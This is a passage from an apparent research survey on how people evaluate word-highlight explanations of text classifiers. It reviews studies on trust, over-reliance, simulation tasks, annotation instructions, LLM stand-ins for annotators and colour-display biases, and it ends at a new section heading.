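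The group without highlights saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, so the experiment measures what highlights add to a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues tested whether LIME highlights of RoBERTa's predictions helped people make decisions. They chose RoBERTa with LIME because human judges had consistently ranked this combination highest among the systems tried.

Adding highlights to a confidence score didn't significantly change how accurately people judged the sentiment of reviews. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights on the words that supported the predicted label (p = 0.24). The difference on book reviews wasn't significant either (p = 0.22). On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The drop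 in accuracy when the classifier was wrong shows over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. An earlier pilot on beer reviews, with a simpler classifier and 50 workers per condition, showed the same pattern.

Book reviews are an exception. When the classifier was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights did 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the classifier's errors on books were easy for most people to see, so workers learned to ignore the classifier. In a sample of written comments, 30% of workers on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews. But they later write that the classifier's errors on books overlapped more with people's own errors, which doesn't fit this explanation well, so the cause is unclear.

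The comments also suggest that few people used highlights to check the classifier's reasoning. Across the two sentiment tasks and a third task with law-school admission questions, 138 workers in the sample mentioned using the explanations. Of these, 29 said they used them to read faster and 17 said they used them to check the AI. If a highlight mostly draws attention to words that support the label, a reader can easily miss a negative ending to a review that starts well.

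There was no group with random highlights, so we don't know whether random colours would have had a similar effect on these reviews.

### When ratings and decisions disagree

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlights chosen by one of the researchers, who picked a short, convincing phrase for each label. On beer reviews, 53% of workers found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the equivalent LIME highlights. On book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Accuracy didn't improve significantly on either. The researchers hadn't planned statistical tests on the ratings and ran none. Still, a gap of 10 to 15 points between explanations that led to similarly accurate decisions is a reason to be cautious about relying on ratings.

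*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer conflict, though it used photographs of meals. Participants decided whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another saw the advice with two kinds of explanation in turn: a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and four photographs of meals it had identified as similar.

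Explanations did raise stated trust in this study, from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. They also raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, so this is evidence in favour of explanations. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0008 suggests, because only 19 people saw advice without explanations, and the degrees of freedom show that the test treated 485 ratings from 84 people as independent.

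The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, because every participant in that group saw both. They trusted the AI more with ingredient lists than with similar photographs (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the lists, so a ranking by trust would have put ingredient lists first. But when the AI was wrong, participants were right 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar photographs. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference between the two.

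Buçinca and colleagues also ran a simulation task, in which 183 other people used the explanations to predict the AI's answer. These participants trusted the AI more with the similar photographs, the opposite of the result for people making real decisions. The researchers attribute this to the simulation task forcing people to examine the explanations, while people making decisions can skim them. A ranking study also forces people to examine explanations, so its results may not carry over to ordinary use.

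Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, report a similar problem in a more consequential setting. They asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants, using their CVs and a score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores. The researchers measured reliance as the distance between a participant's rating and the system's score, which is more sensitive than a yes-or-no choice because people can adjust their ratings partway toward the score.

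Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants who saw explanations stayed closer to them than those who didn't. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought an explanation would help people notice when a score didn't match the CV. They collected the data in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the experiment is older than its publication date suggests.

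In the newest study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the output of several explanation methods, including LIME and saliency maps, with and without written commentary by a large language model. The seven scenarios covered tables, images and text. The commentary raised stated trust by 0.26 points and perceived understanding by 0.35 points on five-point scales (p < 0.001 for both), and people with the least experience of such displays gained the most.

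The experiment was well controlled, but both versions included the visual explanation. It therefore shows what text adds to a highlight or chart, not whether the highlight or chart itself raised trust. Truss and colleagues measured self-reported trust and understanding, so it remains open whether readers of the commentary would be better or worse at rejecting a wrong prediction.

### A small average over ninety studies

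Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 0.194.) This relationship is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The confidence interval is narrow because there are many studies, but the studies differ a great deal. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate a between-study variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, most lie between about 0 and 0.4. A designer who adds explanations to a new system could therefore see almost no change in trust or a moderate increase.

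It's hard to say how much of this applies to word highlights. Atf and Lewis sort the studies by how they presented explanations: 40 used interactive dashboards, 25 used narratives, 20 used visualisations such as charts, and 5 used explanations at several levels of detail. They have no category for highlighted text and don't list the 90 studies, so readers can't count how many used it. The number is probably small. Their search required the word "explainability", which isn't in the abstract of either Lai and Tan or Bansal and colleagues, so it may well have missed both papers.

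Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the results are mostly about stated trust. The inclusion criteria also mention statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers use for questionnaires with several items per concept. This suggests that some of the correlations come from surveys in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. People who like a system tend to rate it highly on everything, so such a correlation is weak evidence that adding an explanation would raise trust.

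The experiments on text don't contradict the average, but they add little support to it. Papenmeier and colleagues asked participants directly about trust and found no increase. Lai and Tan mainly measured behaviour, as did Bansal and colleagues, and the increases both teams found were in reliance.

### Whether more trust is a benefit

Papers that introduce explanation methods usually treat greater trust as an improvement. One reasonable argument for this is that people sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency known as algorithm aversion, and that overcoming this leads to better decisions. Lai and Tan's results fit this argument. Workers who saw highlights followed the classifier more and were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for workers who didn't. The accuracy with highlights was close to the 74.6% that workers achieved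 when the screen showed the classifier's true accuracy.

How far the argument goes depends on who is usually right when the person and the model disagree. Write m for the model's accuracy and h for the person's. If there are two labels and the two make their errors independently, the model is right in this share of disagreements:

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + h(1-m)}$$

For the hotel reviews, with m = 0.87 and h = 0.511, this share is about 86%. A person who gives way to the classifier in a disagreement will usually gain, so even random highlights could improve accuracy by making people more compliant. For the beer reviews, with m = 0.84 and h = 0.82, the share is only 54%. Giving way more often is barely better than chance, which is roughly what Bansal and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which isn't fully true of real errors, but it explains why two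 careful experiments with highlighted words seem to disagree.

Even in the hotel case, the highlights don't have to be informative to have a benefit. Stating the model's true accuracy worked at least as well for getting people to follow a model much better than they are, and people can check that accuracy against the model's record. Persuasive highlights would work just as well for a model that didn't deserve people's trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

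On the view that only well-placed trust is worth having, a good highlight makes people follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Average trust might then go up, go down or stay the same.

There is little evidence that highlights usually produce well-placed trust. On beer reviews, and with the most accurate tweet classifier, they made people more likely to accept errors. The results were more favourable for book reviews. Outside text, people accepted fewer errors when shown similar photographs of meals than when shown ingredient lists, without doing significantly worse when the AI was right. Neither result is strong enough to support a general claim, but they show that over-reliance isn't inevitable.

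Bansal and colleagues designed a display meant to encourage well-placed trust. When the classifier's confidence was below its median, the display highlighted the words for both labels in different colours, so that readers would also see the case against the prediction. People agreed with the classifier less often on those reviews, but overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A likely reason is that the classifier was still right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so doubting all 25 equally does more harm than good. The extra highlights could help only if they let people pick out the 7 it got wrong.

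## Choosing the task and wording the question

A ranking shows which explanation people prefer. Another task will usually provide better support for other claims, such as that highlights help people understand a classifier.

| What the study should show | What participants do | What counts as a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People find one method's highlights more convincing | Rank or rate highlighted versions of a sentence | Nothing |
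| Highlights help people understand the classifier | Predict the classifier's output (a simulation task) | The actual output |
| Highlights help people judge models | Look at explanations from two models and pick the more accurate model | The model with the higher test accuracy |
| Highlights help people decide when to follow a prediction | Accept or overrule predictions | The true label |

In the experiments on tweets, hotel reviews and beer reviews, people accepted or overruled predictions. Ranking is the only task in the table without a right answer, and in each of the other tasks all the methods could fail.

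### Picking the more accurate model

Before Singh and colleagues asked their eleven students about trust, they tested whether explanations helped the students tell a good model from a worse one. The worse model was the damaged copy of the sentiment classifier, with 25% of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed both models' explanations for two sentences. Each model was right about a different one, so students couldn't just pick the model with more correct labels. They answered three questions for each of four explanation methods on each of three datasets, 36 in total.

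On the sentiment sentences, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. They did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but ACD's lead over CD was not significant. The same students had ranked ACD significantly above CD for trust. So ACD's extra rows of phrases made it more appealing than CD but did not clearly make it better for recognising the more accurate model.

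The test is small, with 33 answers per method on sentiment. Students also saw the same three pairs of sentences with all four methods, so they may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

Students presumably picked the model whose colours better fit the meaning of the words. That's a reasonable strategy when the worse model has shuffled weights, since its scores are likely to look odd. It may not work as well for a model with a more ordinary flaw, such as a classifier that handles single words well but ignores "not", because its colours would look sensible on most sentences.

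### Predicting the classifier's label

The most direct test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the classifier will do. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran a simulation task with 445 crowdworkers and a simple neural network that classified film reviews with 83% accuracy. The workers saw a review with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed whether the system had labelled it positive or negative. The instructions and practice questions made clear that the system could be wrong. Nguyen deliberately included many reviews that the system had misclassified (62 of 162).

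The highlights came from four sources: random choice, LIME, omission (deleting each word and measuring the change in probability) and saliency, which here means the plain gradient. Nguyen tried LIME with 500 and with 5,000 samples (altered copies of the text). Averaged over the two numbers of highlighted words, the workers guessed the system's label this often:

| Highlights | All reviews | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
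|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 56.9% | 44.5% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 79.8% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Omission | 86.8% | 90.7% | 80.5% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 88.7% | 79.3% |

Real highlights helped workers a great deal, letting them anticipate about four in five of the classifier's mistakes. In another part of the study, Nguyen replaced some of the top ten saliency words with random ones. Accuracy fell from 86% with no replacements to 65% with eight, so the task can be used to separate good highlights from bad ones. It was much less useful for choosing between good ones, since the top three methods were within two percentage points of each other, even with more than 1,600 judgements for each.

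The results for random highlights suggest that workers paid more attention to the highlighted words than to the review. When the classifier was right, reading the review would have given them the answer, but they answered correctly for only 57% of these reviews.

This matters because the highlighted words were the ones that supported the predicted label. A worker who saw "hilarious" and "funniest" highlighted could guess "positive" without learning anything about how the classifier worked. Workers would probably also do very well if a program looked up the predicted label and used a dictionary to highlight matching words of praise or criticism, even though it never checked which words the classifier used. Random highlights don't control for this, so a study should ideally include a dictionary control too.

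Faithful highlights can also fail the test. Nguyen's second dataset contained messages from newsgroups on Christianity and atheism. In one message from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which were all more common in the Christianity group. The classifier confidently chose Christianity, and deleting only a few highlighted words flipped its prediction, which suggests that the highlights were accurate. But most of the words don't suggest either topic to a lay reader, and workers guessed atheism.

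A simulation task therefore measures a mixture of how faithful highlights are and how easily people can interpret them. This fits the correlations Nguyen found between the share of workers who guessed correctly and the average fall in the predicted label's probability as the top ten words were deleted. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.15 when the classifier was right and between 0.29 and 0.37 when it was wrong. Wrong predictions are more informative because workers can't get the answer by judging the review themselves.

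### Guessing the review's sentiment from a few words

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, where integrated gradients came first, used a similar task with two important differences. Workers saw only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words, with dots replacing the rest. The question was also about the review rather than the model, and workers answered positive, negative or "I don't know".

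When workers saw the top five words from integrated gradients, their combined answer was right for 74 of 100 film reviews, compared with 25 for random words. For 28 of the reviews, workers were right with a smaller set of the method's top words but wrong with a larger one, so showing more words didn't always help.

LIME scored 39.0 overall on film reviews, slightly below the 42.9 for random words, although Nguyen had found it nearly as good as the best methods. The two studies used different classifiers, and the researchers suspect that calculating scores on embeddings caused problems. LIME may also have had too few samples, since they ran every method at its software's default settings and Nguyen's LIME results improved noticeably with more samples. A method's poor result may therefore reflect only how it was implemented.

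Asking about the review's sentiment also makes results on the classifier's mistakes hard to interpret. Suppose the classifier labels a negative review positive, and its top words are "hilarious" and "best". Workers who answer "positive" have correctly identified the classifier's label, but the study counts them as wrong. On 100 misclassified film reviews, workers identified the true sentiment of 21 when shown five words from integrated gradients and 19 when shown five random words. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the explanations exposed the mistakes. This is plausible, but workers did about as badly with random words, and some of the low scores may come from "I don't know" answers. Asking workers for the classifier's label would have made this much clearer.

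### Predicting the label of a changed sentence

One way to stop highlights from giving away the answer is to ask about a different input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, cite Hase and Bansal for the distinction between forward simulation, which is Nguyen's task, and counterfactual simulation. In a counterfactual task, participants see the original input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. The usefulness of the explanation is the gain over predictions made without it:

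$$\Delta = \text{score with explanation} - \text{score without explanation}$$

We could compare highlights by how well they help annotators predict the classifier's behavior, rather than by which ones annotators prefer. In "First good, then bothersome", version A marked "good" in strong red and version B marked "then". We could show each annotator one version with the label "positive" and ask what label the classifier would give if we deleted "good". People who saw version A would probably answer "negative", while people who saw version B might expect the label to stay the same. In the invented figures from earlier, the probability of "positive" drops to 0.35 without "good", so version A leads to the right answer.

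Hong and Roth applied this approach to question answering, with a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the predictor instead of a person. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, both about the same passage, GPT-5-mini received a smaller model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicted the smaller model's answer to the other. Some explanations were highlights turned into sentences, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain part of the passage. Others were rationales that the smaller model wrote.

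Naming the most important word changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24. Having another language model rewrite the highlights more fluently added only about 2 points. These results are a reason to test phrases and sentences as well as words, though word highlights may still be useful for sentiment, where the answer depends much more on single words.

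Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. So most of the gain came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers. Simulation studies with people can have the same problem, and highlights from a different classifier would be a good control. Hong and Roth acknowledge it's an open question how closely a language model's predictions match those people would make.

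### Three tasks with different results

A study of robot conversation illustrates how much the choice of task can matter. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of a robot that has to choose whom in a group to address and what kind of remark to make. A "hierarchical" model made these choices in stages, while a "flat" model made them both at once. A language model turned a simplified account of each decision into a written explanation. Twenty people then watched video clips and did three tasks.

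When participants rated the explanations separately, the hierarchical ones scored slightly higher than the flat ones on a standard satisfaction questionnaire (3.59 against 3.34) and on the researchers' own questions (4.28 against 4.18). Neither difference was significant. When participants saw both explanations of the same decision side by side, they chose the hierarchical one significantly more often (45 times out of 80, against 23 for the flat one; p = 0.014). They accepted both 7 times and neither 5 times. But when participants had to predict what the robot would do, they did about equally well with hierarchical explanations, flat explanations or no explanation.

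These results could both be right, because the hierarchical explanations may be only slightly better and people may notice the difference only in a direct comparison. Participants rated the two kinds on different sets of clips, so differences between clips added noise that the side-by-side choice avoided. The prediction task gave only 40 answers for each kind of explanation, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nigro and colleagues point out that several actions were often plausible, which made prediction hard.

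People may also have liked the hierarchical explanations for reasons unrelated to understanding. These explanations drew on several steps of the decision, so they may have been longer and seemed more thorough. If Nigro and colleagues had run only the side-by-side comparison, they would have found a clear winner without any sign that its practical advantage might be small or absent.

The claim in their abstract that people rated the hierarchical explanations "as more helpful for understanding robot behaviour" is too strong, because the ratings didn't differ significantly. Calling the side-by-side result a preference is also slightly loose, since people were asked which explanation "better aligned with the robot's behaviour".

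### How instructions change the answers

People's judgements of which words matter depend on how the researcher asks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this with 100 sentences from SST-2. Under each of seven sets of instructions, three workers saw each sentence with its true sentiment and marked the important words. Chiang and Lee measured how well the top words from five explanation methods agreed with the marked words. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and kept the best match among the three workers.

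| Instruction | Words marked | Agreement with integrated gradients | Agreement with plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Parts that support it | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
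| Parts that support it, with examples marking few words | 36% | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Parts that support it, with examples marking long phrases | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients agreed best with the workers under two of the instructions and came third under the other five, behind the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it. A researcher who used only the removal instruction would have judged integrated gradients the most plausible method, while one who used the examples with long phrases would have preferred the plain gradient. Many of the gaps between methods are small, and Chiang and Lee report no significance tests for them. But agreement for integrated gradients ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 across the instructions, which is large enough to matter.

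The removal instruction also produced the most agreement between workers. This makes sense, because they can cover a word and check whether the sentiment is still clear. Showing examples didn't increase agreement. The effects of the vaguer wordings are hard to explain. Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" reduced the share of marked words when the instruction referred to "words", but increased it when the instruction referred to "parts".

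These workers marked words but didn't rank explanations, so the evidence for ranking studies is indirect. Still, annotators need some idea of which words are important before they can rank highlights. If the question makes them think about removing words, they may favour a version with two or three strong colours. The word "comprehensive" in Sanyal and Ren's question could easily have the opposite effect.

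### Three questions for the same sentence

Suppose annotators see versions A and B of "First good, then bothersome", along with the classifier's label, "positive". A researcher could ask:

- "Which version would you choose as the reason for this label?"
- "Which version shows the words the classifier used?"
- "Which version makes you trust the classifier most?"

Asking which highlights give the most convincing reason for the predicted label measures plausibility. This question is the best default for a ranking study because annotators can answer it from their knowledge of English alone. It should make clear that the label came from the classifier and may be wrong. Otherwise, annotators who disagree with the label may look for the version that best supports their own reading of the review. If the results favour one method, the researcher can claim that people found its highlights more convincing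 as reasons for the predicted labels.

Annotators can't judge faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, so the question about which words the classifier used doesn't test it. Most annotators will probably choose the version they find more plausible, version A. Some may choose version B because they have heard that neural networks rely on strange cues. Their answers measure what people believe about classifiers, which may be interesting in its own right. To learn whether people can recognise what the classifier used, the researcher has to give them evidence, such as the classifier's output on several related sentences, and check their answers against its behaviour.

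Asking about trust shows which version people say they trust most, but their reasons can be very different. One annotator may choose version A because its colours look sensible. Another may notice that version A shows the classifier ignoring "bothersome", and choose version B because it doesn't reveal such an obvious mistake. If the study is about trust, it's better to have people rate their trust on a scale and to include a group who see no highlights.

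For any of these questions, offering "no difference" and "neither is acceptable" as options would help distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. A researcher asking more than one question should put each to a separate group, since people who have just ranked version A first for one question may do so again for the next to stay consistent. Asking a few pilot participants to explain the question in their own words is also worthwhile. The final report should give the exact wording, because a label such as "human preference" could describe any of the three.

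### Language models in place of annotators

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers would like to replace participants with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models that accept both text and images, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Qwen. They adapted five published studies in which people had used different kinds of explanation, and checked whether each model's responses ranked the explanations in the same order as people's responses did.

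The average rank correlation across all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average (0.88) and Gemma 3 27B the lowest (0.31). All 14 averages were positive, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems.

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so a model that ordered them at random would have a one-in-six chance of matching the human order exactly and a one-in-two chance of a positive correlation with it. In these three studies, the models matched the human order exactly in 18 of 42 cases, compared with 7 expected by chance. That's better than guessing, but models trained on similar text tend to produce similar rankings, so these aren't 42 independent tests.

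Kenny and colleagues also treat the human order as certain. In a study where people learned about blood alcohol levels, the three groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. Another sample of people could plausibly have produced a different order, and the reported confidence intervals don't account for this.

The study most like a ranking study asked people how likely they were to see a film, given different explanations of why a system had recommended it. The models did best on this study, with an average correlation of 0.76 across six conditions. But its explanations differed greatly from each other, while ranking studies of word highlights compare versions of the same sentence with slightly different colours.

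Kenny and colleagues' own argument for why model rankings can work shows why this matters. Write μ for people's average response to an explanation and ε for the model's error in reproducing it. The model is sure to put explanations i and j in the right order if

$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

If a model rates every explanation half a point too high, their order doesn't change. But if people's average ratings of two explanations are 3.5 and 3.4, and the model overrates the second by 0.2 more than the first, it will reverse their order. Ratings are likely to be this close for two gradient methods that differ on a few words.

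When Kenny and colleagues tried a task of classifying short biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. They warn that text classification in general may have this problem. Sentiment is an obvious case, since a current language model rarely needs highlights to understand a film review. Kenny and colleagues also gave the models feature scores as numbers, and a model given "0.45" may not respond as a person does to a word highlighted in bright red.

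They present the method as a supplement to human studies and suggest using it to shortlist explanations before testing them on people. That seems reasonable for explanations that differ a lot. For word highlights, researchers should first check the method against existing human data. The crowdsourcing study comparing integrated gradients with LIME published its workers' answers for individual texts, so a researcher could give a language model the same partly hidden reviews and see whether the same ones are difficult for it.

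## Choosing the sentences and colouring the words

Annotators in a ranking study see coloured text instead of attribution scores. Their judgements depend on which sentences the researcher picked and how a program turned the scores into colours. Either choice can favour one method for reasons that have little to do with its scores.

### How important a coloured word looks

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read highlights as intended. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw 150 short English review sentences with red highlights that supposedly came from a sentiment classifier. They rated how important one random word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

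A program drew new random colour intensities for each worker, without using a classifier. In real explanations, words like "wonderful" tend to have strong colours, so a high rating could come from either the colour or the word. Random intensities remove this connection between word and colour. If people read only the colours, only intensity should affect their ratings.

The researchers dropped 58 of the 7,500 ratings because the word was very long or the answer took a minute or more. They analysed the rest with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which gives each rating a hidden score on a continuous scale:

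$$\eta = f_1(\text{intensity}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + b_{\text{worker}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so the effect of word length, for example, can rise and then fall. The b terms account for workers who generally give high ratings and for unusual sentences. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors. Cut points divide the hidden scale into the seven ratings. In this study, hidden scores from 3.29 to 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4, and those from 5.15 to 7.10 to a rating of 5.

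Intensity had by far the largest effect, and ratings rose with it over nearly the whole range, so people broadly read highlights as intended. But five other factors also had significant effects.

Ratings increased with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The increase is probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Schuff and colleagues have no full explanation for the fall. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than neutral words with the same colour. This suggests that workers were partly answering the easier question of which words they would find important themselves. One worker couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, while noting that the AI had coloured it red.

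Workers also judged colours relative to each other. A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence had stronger colours, even when its own colour was the same. One worker explained a rating of 3 by counting four levels of highlight and placing the word third. Ratings were also lower in longer sentences, perhaps because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a darker word. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suspect that workers gave lower ratings at first to leave room for more extreme cases.

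Some of these effects matter less in a ranking study. All versions of a sentence have the same length and usually appear together, so sentence length and position in the experiment affect every method equally. So do workers' habits with the rating scale, which varied a lot here.

The effects of word length and sentiment don't cancel out when annotators compare methods, because methods colour different words. In "First good, then bothersome", version A colours "good" strong red and version B colours "then" strong red. The two words are equally long, but the red on "then" would probably look less important because "then" has no sentiment. An annotator may therefore see version B as a weaker explanation than its colours indicate. How often this would change a ranking is unknown, because workers in this study rated single words and didn't compare methods.

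### Other languages and real scores

A second experiment used German sentences, 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and position in the experiment again had significant effects, while the strength of a word's colour relative to the others did not. Capital letters and grammatical role mattered this time. If we use the cut points to convert these effects into rating points, an initial capital added about a quarter of a point and full capitals about one point, though the second estimate is very imprecise.

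In a third experiment, 60 new workers saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Schuff and colleagues collected 9,000 ratings across three displays, 3,000 of them for ordinary highlights. Word length and relative colour strength had significant effects, as did word frequency for the first time. Sentence length, sentiment and position in the experiment had no significant effect. This may be because there were fewer ratings, or because integrated gradients tends to give sentiment words strong colours, which makes the effects of word and colour hard to separate.

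### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

The other two displays in the third experiment were attempts to reduce these distortions. One adjusted the colours. The statistical model from the first experiment can predict how important a word will look, u(s, x), from its intensity s and its other properties x. Schuff and colleagues defined the bias as the difference from the prediction for a reference word with the same intensity:

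$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

A program lowers the colour intensity of words with a positive bias and raises it for words with a negative bias. Changing one word's colour also changes how the others compare with it, so the program goes through the sentence many times, making smaller adjustments each time.

The correction didn't work very well. Ratings no longer drifted during the experiment, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but that drift wasn't significant with ordinary highlights in the third experiment either. The word-length effect changed shape but, in their judgement, remained just as distorting. Ratings also rose overall, by between half a point and one point.

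The reference word may be partly responsible. The program picked it from random combinations of properties, and it is 24.6 characters long. But the researchers had excluded words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so the prediction for the reference word lies outside the range of the data.

The other display replaced the colours with a bar chart. Each word had a bar in a separate area, and the bars took up the same space whatever the word's length, which eliminated the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues had also expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to each other, because every bar has a visible minimum and maximum, but people still did so. Most of the other distortions didn't improve either.

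Readers may also dislike bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a classifier. The experts saw the classifier's attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that some researchers use as attribution scores, as background colours, text of varying darkness or bars under the words. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of background colours at 2.58 out of 5 on average, and bars at 1.75. Bars also caused the most frustration and took the most effort.

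All three displays used the same kind of score, so the display alone changed how helpful people found it. Only five people took part, which limits the evidence however many abstracts they rated. Abstracts are also much longer than the sentences in the study by Schuff and colleagues, which had at most 11 tokens, and a row of bars is presumably easier to read under a short sentence.

The two results are compatible, since people can read bars more accurately and still like them less. A researcher could use coloured backgrounds for the main study, because that is what users will normally see, and repeat part of it with bars. If the methods rank differently with bars, the colouring is affecting the result.

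### Colours on neighbouring words

Readers take in phrases as well as words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour on "New" changes how important "York" looks. They used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. Sixty-four workers saw random colour intensities, and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a family of methods that estimates each word's contribution by averaging over different combinations of words.

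When the colour intensities were random, a strongly coloured word on the left made a moderately coloured word look more important if the two formed a phrase, which psychologists call assimilation. If they didn't form a phrase, a more strongly coloured neighbour on either side made the word look less important (a contrast effect). Colouring the words by SHAP score also produced both effects, but within phrases they came from the neighbour on the right. Jacovi and colleagues think this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other.

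There is reasonable evidence that neighbouring words affect how a word's highlight looks, but the details are less certain. With random intensities, two of the three significant effects had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, and the direction of the effect changed between the two sets of scores. A researcher should still expect "good" to look different after a bright "very" than after a pale one.

The study also repeated several of the earlier findings. The table shows which factors had a significant effect in each experiment with ordinary highlights, leaving out the SHAP scores:

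| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Colour strength relative to other words | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
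| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Word's sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |

Only word length was significant in all four. A researcher who checks for only one distortion should therefore compare the lengths of the methods' top-scored words. If one method's top words average eight letters and another's average four, some of the first method's advantage may come from its larger coloured boxes.

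### Why studies use short sentences

Sanyal and Ren picked sentences of 5 to 25 words "for easier visualizations", and Singh and colleagues had a similar limit. The upper limit keeps the reading manageable. An annotator who ranks three versions of a 25-word sentence has to compare 75 words. Three versions of a 500-word review would total 1,500 words, and few people would read them all with care. The lower limit removes fragments with hardly anything to highlight.

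Short sentences leave less room for methods to differ. Suppose a display highlights the top 20% of words. A 5-word sentence then has one highlighted word, with 5 possible choices. A 25-word sentence has five highlighted words, and the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{25}{5} = 53{,}130$$

Two methods that picked words at random would choose the same set one time in 5 for the short sentence and one time in 53,130 for the long one. The expected overlap is 20% in both cases, but in the short sentence the two methods agree completely or not at all, while in the long one they share at least one word about 71% of the time.

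If a five-word sentence contains "wonderful", most methods will presumably give it the top score, so they will agree on the top word much more often than the one time in 5 expected from random picks. A study with many short sentences may then find only small differences between methods that disagree a lot on longer text. Graded colours reduce the problem, since two methods can share a top word and still colour the rest differently, but the difference may be too faint to notice.

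The number of highlighted words has a similar effect. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six explanation methods on a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The methods generally agreed more as the number of selected words approached the length of the text. If a display colours every word, all the methods select the same words and differ only in how intensely they colour them.

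### Why the results may not carry over to full reviews

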